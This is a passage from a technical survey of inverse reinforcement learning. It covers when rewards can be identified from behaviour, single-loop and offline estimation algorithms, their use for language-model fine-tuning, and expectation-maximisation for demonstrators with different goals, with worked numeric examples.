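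Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, relies on this assumption less visibly. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learned policy, while the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. The classifier gives a transition from s to s′ the score g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to recover the reward and h to absorb the shaping.

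When the classifier can do no better than guess, Kang shows, its score equals log π(a | s) for β = 1. That is the information the choice probabilities already contained. Kang proves that g is then the true reward up to a constant, provided that

- the true reward and g depend only on the state;
- transitions are deterministic;
- every state can follow some state, and a chain of shared predecessors connects all the states;
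- training has reached the equilibrium exactly.

The proof is based on the error in h, which is the difference between h and the true state value. If a state has two possible successors, matching the score on both transitions forces the error to be the same at both successors. When enough states share predecessors, the error is the same everywhere, so g can be wrong only by a constant. On the chessboard, squares that share a predecessor always have the same colour, so the error on black squares can differ from the error on white squares.

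Dropping any of the other conditions also makes the reward ambiguous again. If g may depend on the action, the shaped rewards of the two rooms are as good a solution as zero. If training stops early, the score partly describes the learned policy instead of the demonstrator. If transitions are random, the score may be unable to match the action probabilities exactly. At a level crossing, for example, the score depends on whether the crossing was open, but the probability of choosing that route does not. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned transition model. This removes the mismatch, but the reward can still be recovered only if constant potentials are the only ones with the same expected value under every action.

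### A few known features

A reward built from a few features can express fewer of the potential-based changes that leave behaviour unchanged. For linear rewards in tasks of fixed length, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test of whether two sets of weights produce the same distribution of trajectories. Two sets of weights do so exactly when their difference lies in the *null space* of the Hessian of the min-max loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and its null space is the set of directions in which the loss has no curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that this null space is the same for all weights θ. The Hessian depends on the features and the environment but not on the demonstrations, so an analyst can run the test before collecting any data.

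The three-route commute fails this condition. The ring road takes 15 minutes with 0 lights, the river road 13 minutes with 2, and the route through the centre 11 minutes with 4. Minutes and lights add up to 15 on every route, so adding the same amount to both weights changes the value of every route equally. For a single choice like this one, the Hessian is proportional to the covariance matrix of the features under the policy, and the sum of minutes and lights has zero variance.

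With β = 1, weights of −1 per minute and −1.32 per light fit the ten trips as well as weights of 0 and −0.32, which describe a driver who doesn't care about time. The earlier examples arrived at a single k only because they fixed the weight on a minute at −1. The two sets of weights make different predictions if roadworks add ten minutes to the ring road: under the first, the driver almost stops using it, while under the second, the driver's choices don't change. A log that also included choices in which two extra lights save three minutes would distinguish them, because minutes and lights would no longer always trade one for one.

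Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much features can help to identify the reward in a model of a firm's investment decisions. Each of the model's 400 states combines the firm's capital with a productivity shock that the firm cannot influence. Even with data from two environments, an unrestricted reward is far from identifiable. But the true reward is a weighted sum of three features: output, existing capital after depreciation, and investment. Given these features, the same data determine the weights exactly, with no unknown constant. If the firm also cared about something outside these features, such as its reputation, the method could still produce a single set of incorrect weights.

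### Several environments

In the two-room example, watching the agent after the door has jammed would settle the question. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents share a reward but act under different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant, provided the two settings differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this condition fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same non-trivial change in the reward.

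The open and jammed doors satisfy this condition. When the door is jammed, both actions at A lead to the same state, so any potential changes their rewards by the same amount. When the door is open, the changes are equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), so only a constant potential changes the two rewards equally in both cases.

For larger problems, Rolland and colleagues turn the condition into a calculation. In each environment, the reward can be written in terms of that environment's unknown state values. Equating the expressions from two environments gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 cells, two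 levels of randomness in the agent's movements were enough to identify the reward up to a constant, as were two discount factors with a single level of randomness. When only the discount factor varies, the condition on the transition probabilities is the same one that makes state-only rewards identifiable.

Environments that pass the rank test may still require an unrealistic amount of data to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward. Suppose the door in the second environment jams only one time in a hundred. Under the shaped reward, the probability of staying in A is then 0.504, and distinguishing this from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 70,000 choices. If the door always jams, seven choices are enough. The rank is also sensitive to errors in the transition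 probabilities, so Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter test for estimated transitions, which requires a margin proportional to the estimation error.

The remedy also assumes that the reward is the same in both settings and that the agents have adapted to each. Two people with the same tastes but different, known degrees of patience are hard to find. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent through an environment that changes over time, which suits economic data.

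A known deadline can substitute for a second environment. On the last step the agent has no future to consider, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards. In the two rooms, an agent in A would stay on its last step with probability 0.88 under the shaped reward, even with the door open, and with probability 0.5 under the true reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing how the policy changes as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change with time, the analyst must know what the final state is worth, and the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. In the chessboard example the reward again cannot be determined, because the piece's colour at each step is fixed in advance.

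Behaviour cannot fully identify the reward, however many environments we observe, if the state includes something like the weather, which evolves independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that any function of the weather can be added to the reward without changing behaviour in any of the environments. This particular ambiguity does not harm prediction, since an agent's preferences about weather it cannot affect do not change its actions.

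That suggests a less demanding goal than recovering the reward, which is to predict the right policy in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition for when every reward compatible with the observed environments does this. It holds when watching the agent in the new environment would add nothing to what the analyst already knows about the reward. They tested this on a 400-state grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The reward remained ambiguous however many agents they observed, but after four agents in four wind patterns, observing more added no information. The reward fitted to those four differed from the true one but still gave the correct policy under a wind pattern that none of them had faced.

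### Transfer with an estimated reward

These results assume that the analyst knows the policies exactly. When the policies are estimated from a finite log, sampling error in the recovered reward also carries over to the new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) studied the transfer of recovered rewards, and their guarantee for the reward parameters requires data that cover all the states.

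Hao and colleagues analyse the case where the demonstrations come from a source environment but the reward is meant for a target environment with different transition probabilities, discounting or randomness in choice. The obvious, modular method estimates an anchored reward from the source and then plans in the target as if that reward were exact, so an error in solving the source equations causes a proportional error in the target's action values. Their coupled method solves the equations of both environments together. Near the true solution, this cancels the proportional effect and leaves only higher-order terms, such as the square of the error. Both methods still have errors from the limited sample of source transitions and from the target data. Hao and colleagues report that experiments with a sepsis treatment simulator agree with the theory.

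With the coupled method, the analyst needs target data while estimating the reward, so a reward learned once cannot simply be passed on to the next user. The method's guarantees also require the source data to cover the states and actions that matter in the target, which is hardest to achieve when the two environments are very different.

Both methods take the anchor as given, and a wrong anchor can cause a larger error than sampling does. Suppose the estimated probability of staying in A, from a log of the two rooms, is 0.52 instead of 0.5, and everything else is estimated correctly. With the reward for staying anchored at zero, the estimated reward for moving from A is −0.12, and the prediction for the jammed door is 0.53. A longer log would bring that prediction closer to 0.5. If the agent's true rewards were the shaped ones, the correct prediction would be 0.88, but a longer log would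 still lead to 0.5.

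## Estimating without solving the planning problem at every step

Every gradient step on the likelihood changes the reward, and each new reward requires a new policy. A search of 1,000 steps therefore solves 1,000 planning problems and uses each solution, except the last, only once.

### Nested planning and the bus engines

Rust's 1987 study of dynamic discrete choice modelled how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace a bus company's engines. Keeping an old engine saves money this month but raises the risk of a breakdown later, so each decision depends on future ones. Rust's *nested fixed-point algorithm* estimates the costs behind such decisions with two loops. The outer loop adjusts a few reward parameters to increase the likelihood. For each set of parameters tried, the inner loop applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge.

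Kang considers solving the planning problem at every step statistically right but often too computationally demanding. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the inner loop that solves it needs about 690 rounds to guarantee that the initial error has shrunk by a factor of a thousand, and each round covers every state and action. An engine described only by its mileage, in 100 bins, has 100 states. Adding three more measurements with 100 bins each raises the number to 100 million. The inner loop also needs the transition probabilities, and errors in them carry over to the estimated costs.

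Su and Judd removed the nesting in 2012 by using a single optimiser to solve for the reward parameters and the state values together, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint. Intermediate guesses can violate the equation, as long as the final answer satisfies it. The method still needs the transition probabilities, and the number of unknowns still grows with the number of states.

### Reading values off observed choices

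In 1993, Hotz and Miller introduced the *conditional-choice-probability estimator*, which requires less computation. It infers the values from how often people chose each action. An invented version of the bus problem shows how it works.

Suppose an engine is either fresh or worn, and let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. A fresh engine left in service has a 10% chance of becoming worn within the month. A worn engine stays worn unless replaced, and replacing either kind always gives a fresh engine next month. In the log, the manager replaces 2% of fresh engines and 20% of worn ones.

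Replacement is the anchor action, with the same cost in both states. It also leads to the same future from both states, so Q(fresh, replace) equals Q(worn, replace). Under a Boltzmann policy, V(s) = Q(s, replace) − log π(replace | s). Therefore

V(fresh) − V(worn) = ln 0.20 − ln 0.02 = 2.30

This difference already includes all the later consequences of wear, and we obtained it without any planning. For a worn engine, the overall value of keeping it exceeds that of replacing it by the log-odds of the two choices, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Keeping it also means starting next month with an engine worth 2.30 less, so the immediate reward for keeping it must be 1.39 + 0.9 × 2.30 = 3.46 higher than for replacing it. The same calculation for a fresh engine gives 3.89 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.30 = 4.10. The immediate reward for running a worn engine is therefore 0.64 a month lower than for running a fresh one.

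Few anchor actions return the world to a single state. In general, the analyst simulates trajectories that always take the anchor action and adds up −log π along the way. This needs a transition model, whose errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kang therefore says that neither classical method suits large problems, because Rust's needs too much computation and Hotz and Miller's needs too much data.

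The estimator is also sensitive to rare choices. In 200 months with fresh engines, we would expect four replacements. Observing five instead of three lowers the estimated difference in state values by 0.51. Rust's method is steadier when there are many mileage bins, because it fits a few parameters to all the choices together. Aguirregabiria and Mira's compromise uses the fitted reward to recompute the choice probabilities, then estimates the reward again.

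### One policy step for each reward step

ML-IRL, the algorithm that Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, keeps a single policy throughout the search and improves it a little each time the reward changes. One iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy that picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of these values.
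3. Draw one trajectory from the demonstrations.
4. Generate one trajectory with the new policy.
5. Add to θ a small multiple of the discounted reward gradient along the demonstrated trajectory minus the same quantity along the generated one.

Step 1 evaluates a given policy, which is easier than finding the best one but can still take a lot of computation. For large problems, Zeng and colleagues replace steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains neural networks for the values and the policy.

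The choice between L and R shows how noisy step 5 is. The demonstrator picks L with probability 0.8, and the model at θ = 0 picks it with probability 0.5. If L counts as 1 and R as 0, the demonstrator's choice minus the model's is +1 40% of the time, −1 10% of the time and zero otherwise. The average is 0.3, the correct slope per choice. At the best fit, +1 and −1 each still occur 16% of the time, so θ keeps moving around the best fit unless the steps are small.

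Small reward steps also keep the policy close to optimal for the current reward. Suppose the policy's action values differ from the optimal ones by at most some gap. One policy step multiplies the gap by at most γ, and one reward step adds an amount proportional to its length. If a reward step can add at most 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the gap settles at 0.1 or less. Halving the reward step halves that limit. A method in which the policy adapts quickly while the reward changes slowly is called a *two-time-scale* method.

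Zeng and colleagues fix the number of iterations K in advance and make the reward step proportional to 1/√K. They prove that the squared length of the likelihood gradient, averaged over the K iterations, falls as 1/√K. Bringing this average below ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻² iterations. Because the bound applies to the squared gradient, halving the gradient takes 16 times as many iterations. The theorem assumes that the starting state's influence fades at a steady rate under every policy, and that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with θ.

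The gradient can be small even when the fit is poor. Suppose the reward of L is θ₁θ₂ and the reward of R is zero. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 the gradient is zero, so an algorithm that starts there never moves. Its policy picks L half the time, although the demonstrator picks it 80% of the time. Neural networks can have similar points because they also multiply the weights of successive layers. A linear reward rules this out by making the expected likelihood concave, but potential shaping can still leave the reward ambiguous.

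### Robot simulations and transfer

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, using one demonstrated trajectory per task. They fitted one version whose reward depends only on the state and another whose reward also depends on the action. The table gives the total reward, averaged over six runs. GAIL imitates the demonstrator by adversarial training, and f-IRL fits a state-only reward by matching the states the demonstrator visits.

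| Task | Cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL, state reward | ML-IRL, state–action reward | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 3,075 | 2,981 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,176 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 4,464 | 3,961 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,363 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
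| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,227 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

One of the two ML-IRL versions has the best score in every row, but picking the better version after seeing the scores favours ML-IRL. The better version leads f-IRL by 9% on Ant and by less than 3% on the other tasks. The much larger gap to cloning is easier to trust. Cloning had only one trajectory to learn from, whereas all the other methods could train in the simulator.

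Zeng and colleagues tested transfer between two versions of the Ant robot with different dynamics. They inferred a reward from a demonstration by the first robot and then trained the second robot on that reward. ML-IRL with a state-only reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, 130 for adversarial IRL and −1 for IQ-Learn. Training on the true reward scored 320. ML-IRL scored 222 when it inferred the reward directly in the second robot's environment from the first robot's trajectory. The inferred rewards were therefore useful under new dynamics, but much less so than the true reward.

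### A global optimum for very wide networks

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory from linear rewards to two-layer neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Training adjusts only the first layer, and the second layer's weights stay fixed at random signs. In a very wide network, each unit's weights need to move only slightly, so hardly any units switch on or off. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights, so the concavity of the linear case still holds, up to an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the width.

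Their algorithm also replaces the exact policy evaluation with one approximate update of the action values. The price is a much slower guaranteed rate, on the order of ε⁻⁸ steps. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of steps by 256, compared with 4 in the 2022 theorem. The proof needs three assumptions:

- every policy forgets its starting state at a steady rate;
- the soft Bellman update is a contraction for the linearised value network;
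- the visited states and actions are spread out enough that they do not cluster around any one boundary between active and inactive units.

Zhang and colleagues' final bound limits the loss in log-likelihood but not the distance between the estimated and true rewards, although they describe the outcome as recovering the true reward. The bound also assumes that the true reward of one action is already known.

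The experiments used soft actor-critic and ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the theorem does not cover them. The new algorithm beat f-IRL on all four tasks, scoring 3,263 on Hopper, 5,075 on Half-Cheetah, 5,182 on Walker and 4,920 on Ant.

Zhang and colleagues also report higher scores for IQ-Learn than the 2022 comparison did. They give it 3,546 on Hopper and 5,134 on Walker, and mark both scores as copied from the original IQ-Learn paper. The 2022 comparison used scores of 2,981 and 3,961 from its own runs. With the copied scores, IQ-Learn would have beaten both versions of ML-IRL on these two tasks. The original runs may have used different demonstrations, but the ranking depends on who ran IQ-Learn.

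### What IQ-Learn gives up for speed

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids planning by training a network for the action values directly. Any set of action values Q gives a Boltzmann policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives a reward to go with it:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The method never has to compute a policy for a given reward, because one network supplies both the policy and the reward. Kang shows that the main part of its objective is the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves this likelihood unchanged but changes the reward r_Q by potential shaping. Only a penalty on large rewards selects one of these equally likely rewards.

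In the two-room example, the penalty selects the zero reward even if the agent's actual reward is the shaped one. IQ-Learn would then mispredict the agent's behaviour after the door jams.

Zeng and colleagues instead argued that IQ-Learn failed to transfer because its network satisfies the soft Bellman equation only approximately. Better training could reduce that error but not remove the ambiguity that Kang describes. ML-IRL's restriction to state-only rewards may also explain part of its advantage in the transfer test. IQ-Learn remains attractive for imitating behaviour in a fixed environment, where the choice among equivalent rewards makes no difference.

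### Learning inside an estimated world

ML-IRL generates new trajectories as it learns, which is impossible when trying out a policy could harm a patient. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to use only recorded data. The adapted method, Offline ML-IRL, uses the demonstrator's trajectories and a set of recorded transitions, which may come from other policies. It first trains several neural networks to predict the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. It then runs the single-loop algorithm in this learned model, penalising actions whose results are hard to predict.

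The method maximises an approximation to the likelihood. For each recorded action, the approximation error is γ times the difference between the expected next-state value under the learned model and under the real dynamics. In the level-crossing example, an open crossing is worth 6.6 more than a closed one (24 minutes at 0.275 a minute). If the learned model puts the chance of an open crossing at 0.6 instead of 0.5, each recorded use of the shortcut adds an error of 0.66, while trips on the main road add none. The transition data therefore need to cover only the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with such coverage and linear rewards, the likelihood at any stationary point is close to the maximum.

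That likelihood, however, still assumes that the demonstrator plans with the learned model. Suppose a driver never takes the shortcut, and the model wrongly predicts that the shortcut always takes 11 minutes. The method can fit the driver's choices perfectly by inferring that the driver dislikes crossings, even though the driver only wanted to save time. Data that cover the demonstrator's own actions are enough for a good fit but may not be enough to find the right reward.

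The uncertainty penalty can also bias the estimated reward, since a real driver does not avoid roads just because the analyst has little data on them. In a one-off choice, the fit determines only the reward minus the penalty, so an action with a penalty of 2 gets a fitted reward that is 2 too high.

The 2023 experiments used D4RL, a collection of recorded robot data. The "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, the "medium-replay" data come from that policy's training history, and the "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert data. Each test also used 5,000 expert demonstrations. In the table, ValueDICE is an imitation method, and CLARE is another offline IRL method that uses a learned model of the environment.

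| Transition data | Task | Offline ML-IRL | Best other method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Hopper | 2,453 | 3,073 (ValueDICE) | 3,512 |
| Medium | Half-Cheetah | 7,641 | 4,472 (cloning) | 12,175 |
| Medium | Walker | 3,989 | 3,191 (ValueDICE) | 5,384 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 3,046 | 3,073 (ValueDICE) | 3,512 |
| Medium-replay | Half-Cheetah | 9,237 | 4,472 (cloning) | 12,175 |
| Medium-replay | Walker | 3,995 | 3,191 (ValueDICE) | 5,384 |
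| Medium-expert | Hopper | 3,347 | 3,350 (CLARE) | 3,512 |
| Medium-expert | Half-Cheetah | 11,231 | 4,472 (cloning) | 12,175 |
| Medium-expert | Walker | 4,201 | 3,191 (ValueDICE) | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL won six of the nine tests and lost all three on Hopper, one of them by 20%. As the theory predicts, its scores were highest with the medium-expert data, which cover the expert's behaviour best. Its lead on Half-Cheetah is large enough that the result does not depend on the details of the comparison.

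### Doing without a world model

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, uses neither a learned world nor a separate policy. The inputs are a log of transitions and the expert demonstrations within it. The method alternates between fitting action values to the current reward and fitting a reward to the current action values. For the action values it uses *conservative Q-learning*, which reduces the squared error in the soft Bellman equation plus a multiple of the following penalty for each logged step:

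log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)

The penalty lowers the values of actions that are missing from the log. When β = 1, it equals −log π(a | s), so reducing it increases the likelihood of the logged actions. Park notes that the likelihood has no gradient with respect to the reward while the action values are held fixed. The reward step regresses the reward towards Q(s, a) − γV(s′), the reward that the action values imply. The likelihood can therefore influence the reward only through the penalty. If the log mixes the expert's actions with those of poor drivers, the penalty favours both.

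Park's convergence proof assumes that each full round brings any two reward estimates closer together. A second theorem, which also assumes that the demonstrations identify the reward, states that the demonstrator's policy earns the highest possible return under the learned reward. The example of eight choices out of ten contradicts this. The best-fitting reward is higher for L, so always choosing L would earn more than the demonstrator does by choosing it 80% of the time.

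With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML outperformed behavioural cloning and two imitation methods on three of four MuJoCo tasks, while ValueDICE was slightly ahead on Half-Cheetah. With ten demonstrations, BiCQL-ML matched or beat them all. Park trained the final policies in the simulator, so only the reward was learned from the fixed log. The comparison leaves out Offline ML-IRL, the more complex method that BiCQL-ML is meant to improve on.

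Using logged next states in place of a transition model can also make the values diverge. Kang gives an example with two states, in which state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads back to itself. A one-parameter approximation assigns them the values w and 2w, and because there are no rewards, the correct solution is w = 0. If γ = 0.99 and 99% of the data come from state 1, each update from state 1 moves w towards 0.99 × 2w, almost twice its present value. The updates from state 2 are too rare to counteract this, so w grows without limit. Holding the target fixed and solving a full regression in each round also diverges, because each round multiplies w by 1.94.

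The obvious alternative, directly minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, gives a biased answer when transitions are random. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, its correct value is 4.5. The sampled targets are 0 and 9, so the squared error is 20.25 even at the correct value. A learner can reduce this error by making its value estimates for the two next states more similar, even though their true values differ.

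Kang describes a correction that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues proposed in 2025. A second function estimates the average value of the next state, here 5. Its squared error is 25, the variance of the next-state value. Subtracting γ² × 25 = 20.25 from the first error leaves zero, the correct value. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates gradient steps on the two functions.

The full objective adds this corrected error to the negative log-likelihood, but only for the anchor action, whose reward is known. The method needs only logged transitions and the anchor's reward, and it can recover the reward in the states the demonstrator visits. As with other anchor-based methods, the log must contain enough examples of the anchor action. The method is guaranteed to converge to the best solution only if the networks can represent the true values and the shape of the objective meets further conditions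 that may be hard to check in practice.

### Fitting the policy first

The likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy, so an analyst can also fit the policy first and work out the reward afterwards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this idea into a method called GenPQR. Its inputs are logged transitions, a reference policy μ and the average reward g(s) that μ should receive in each state. With β = 1, it works as follows:

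1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, and let û(s, a) be the logarithm of the predicted probability.
2. Fit Q by repeated regression. In each round, the target for a logged step is û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b), with Q taken from the previous round.
3. Return the reward r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

In the bus-engine example, if μ always replaces the engine and g is zero, the method gives the same reward of 3.46 for keeping a worn engine. Randomness in the next state does not bias the regressions because the target stays fixed within each round.

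The logged data must include enough of the actions that μ would take and of the states they lead to. Rare actions are a particular problem because the logarithm magnifies small errors in their probabilities. The guarantee also requires functions that can nearly represent the target in every round. Kang's two-state example violates this condition because the target has the same value in both states, while the approximation forces one value to be twice the other.

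The 2025 experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier two-stage method that learns its values only from steps where the demonstrator took the anchor action. Both used the same estimated policy. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. GenPQR's advantage was largest with 40 actions, where its error was below 0.5 and DeepPQR's was above 4. The simulation had deterministic transitions and an anchor whose true reward was zero, so these results do not show how either method performs with a wrong anchor.

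A second source of data can replace the anchor. In a problem with 20 actions, the researchers added 5,000 trajectories that recorded states and noisy reward measurements but no actions. These data supply the average reward in each state under the demonstrator's own policy, which can serve as g. The error fell from 0.443 with the anchor to 0.210 with the added data.

Belomestny and colleagues also fit the policy first, by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity, and then choose a compatible reward by least squares. They assume the data are one long trajectory from a demonstrator whose behaviour has settled into a steady pattern. They measure the error over the states and actions in that pattern, so their bounds give only weak guarantees for rarely visited states. If the transition probabilities are unknown, they approximate the next-state averages with a fixed set of functions. The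 resulting error bound has separate terms for the errors from estimating the policy, from this approximation and from the step-by-step computation.

### Fine-tuning language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to assign a high probability to responses that people wrote, so it is behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) applies reward learning to such demonstrations and finds that it improves supervised fine-tuning.

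The steps of ML-IRL also apply in this setting. For each prompt, the algorithm takes the human response and samples another from the current model. A reward step raises the score of the human response relative to the sample, and a policy step then shifts the model towards responses with higher scores. Each pair resembles preference data in which the human response is always preferred, although nobody has compared the two. Once the model's responses have the same distribution as the human ones, the reward steps cancel on average.

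These methods are convenient for text because its transitions are known and deterministic. They need no world model, and the maximum-likelihood and min-max objectives agree on any set of responses. But an unrestricted reward cannot fit the demonstrations better than an unrestricted clone, because the logarithm of the clone's policy is a valid reward. If people answered a question briefly 80% of the time, inverse reinforcement learning and cloning would both learn to answer briefly at that rate.

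Any gain must therefore come from how the reward generalises or from how the training proceeds. A reward that scores whole responses by qualities common to many prompts, such as whether they answer the question, can also rank responses to prompts that no person answered. Demonstrations give only indirect evidence about bad responses, since people rarely write bad responses on purpose. In their work on Offline ML-IRL, Zeng and colleagues suggest learning rewards from both demonstrations and human preferences, which would add direct comparisons between better and worse behaviour.

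## Expectation-maximisation for demonstrators with different goals

The methods described so far fit one reward to the whole log, even if it mixes people with different goals.

### One reward for two drivers

Suppose two commuters share a car, and the log does not record who was driving. Each can take the ring road (15 minutes, no lights), the river road (13 minutes, two lights) or the centre (11 minutes, four lights). Both give each minute a weight of −1 and have β = 1. The first doesn't mind lights (k = 0) and goes through the centre on 87% of trips. The second minds them a lot (k = 2) and takes the ring road on 87% of trips. Each takes the river road on 12% of trips.

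If the two commuters drive equally often, their trips average two lights. A single reward matches this average at k = 1, where all three routes are worth −15, so the model predicts each route for a third of the trips. For the river road, that is almost three times as often as either commuter takes it. Logging more trips would make the estimate of k = 1 more precise but would not correct this error.

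Feng, Jiang and Tang (2024), in *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition*, measured the prediction error that such a compromise causes. They simulated a radar that switches between three tasks, each with its own weights on signal quality, bandwidth and transmission power, and mixed 1,000 trajectories from each task. A single neural-network reward fitted by maximum likelihood mispredicted 48% of the radar's actions. When they fitted several rewards by expectation-maximisation (EM), the error fell to 7%.

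Demonstrators can also share a reward but differ in reliability. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues point out that much earlier work on several experts assumed this.

### The mixture model

An *intention* is one of several reward functions that may have produced a trajectory. The mixture model has K of them. For each trajectory, chance first picks intention k with probability ρ_k, the intention's *share*. The demonstrator then follows the Boltzmann policy for the reward weights θ_k until the trajectory ends. The analyst sees the trajectory ξ_i but not the intention, so its probability is a sum over all the possibilities:

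P(ξ_i) = Σ_k ρ_k P(ξ_i | θ_k)

Here P(ξ_i | θ_k) is the product of the action probabilities along the trajectory. The starting state and the transitions contribute the same factor under every intention, so the formula omits them. The log-likelihood of N trajectories is

L = Σ_i log Σ_k ρ_k P(ξ_i | θ_k)

Because the log does not record the intentions, the sum inside the logarithm ties all the rewards together.

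A mixture can be detected only if each trajectory contains several choices. Suppose 40 people each choose between L and R once, and 22 pick L. A single intention with P(L) = 0.55 fits as well as any mixture with the same average. Two choices per person are still too few to determine a mixture of two intentions. The mixture has three unknowns (P(L) for each intention and the share of people with the first intention), but the data give only two free frequencies (the shares of people who pick L twice and once). Three choices per person give three free frequencies, as many as there are unknowns.

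### Deriving the two steps

EM starts from a guess at the shares and reward weights. The first step, the E-step, applies Bayes' rule to find the probability that intention k produced trajectory i:

z_ik = ρ_k P(ξ_i | θ_k) / Σ_j ρ_j P(ξ_i | θ_j)

This probability is the *responsibility* of intention k for trajectory i. The responsibilities for each trajectory add up to 1.

The second step, the M-step, uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For any positive weights z_ik that add up to 1 over the intentions,

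log Σ_k ρ_k P(ξ_i | θ_k) ≥ Σ_k z_ik log [ρ_k P(ξ_i | θ_k) / z_ik]

If the weights are the current responsibilities, every fraction in brackets equals P(ξ_i), so the two sides are equal. If we then hold the responsibilities fixed and change the shares and reward weights to raise the right side, the likelihood rises by at least as much, because the left side can't be lower than the right. An EM iteration therefore never reduces the likelihood.

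The right side is also much easier to maximise. Summed over the trajectories, and without the terms in which only z_ik appears, it is

Σ_k Σ_i z_ik log ρ_k + Σ_k Σ_i z_ik log P(ξ_i | θ_k)

Only the first part contains the shares. It has the same form as the log-likelihood of a coin, with fractional counts, so the best share is the average responsibility:

ρ_k = (1/N) Σ_i z_ik

The second part splits into K separate problems, one per intention. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, who derived these steps, observed that each problem is to maximise the same log-likelihood as MLIRL, with trajectory i weighted by z_ik, so a trajectory with a responsibility of 0.3 counts as three-tenths of a demonstration.

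Every iteration therefore needs K reward fits, each with its own repeated planning. The fits need not be complete, because a few gradient steps preserve the guarantee as long as they raise each weighted likelihood. For long trajectories, the E-step needs logarithms, because the product of 2,000 probabilities of 0.5 is about 10⁻⁶⁰², which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero.

### Four people with ten choices each

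Suppose four people each choose between L and R ten times, and they pick L 9, 8, 3 and 2 times. A single reward fitted to all their choices gives P(L) = 22/40 = 0.55, which is far from the rate at which any of them chose L.

Suppose two intentions have equal shares, and P(L) starts at 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The sequence with nine Ls has probability 0.6⁹ × 0.4 under the first intention and 0.4⁹ × 0.6 under the second. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5⁸ = 25.6, so the first intention's responsibility for this sequence is 25.6/26.6 = 0.96. Its responsibilities for the other three people's sequences are 0.92, 0.16 and 0.08.

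The M-step counts choices using these weights. The responsibilities add up to 2.13, so the first intention's new share is 2.13/4 = 0.53. Its new P(L) is

(0.96 × 9 + 0.92 × 8 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.08 × 2) / (10 × 2.13) = 0.78

The same calculation with the remaining weights gives 0.28 for the second intention. With β = 1 and R's reward fixed at zero, L's reward is now 1.29 under the first intention and −0.92 under the second.

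| | P(L) under the two intentions | First intention's responsibilities | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.16, 0.08 | −26.06 |
| After one iteration | 0.78, 0.28 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.01, 0.00 | −22.81 |
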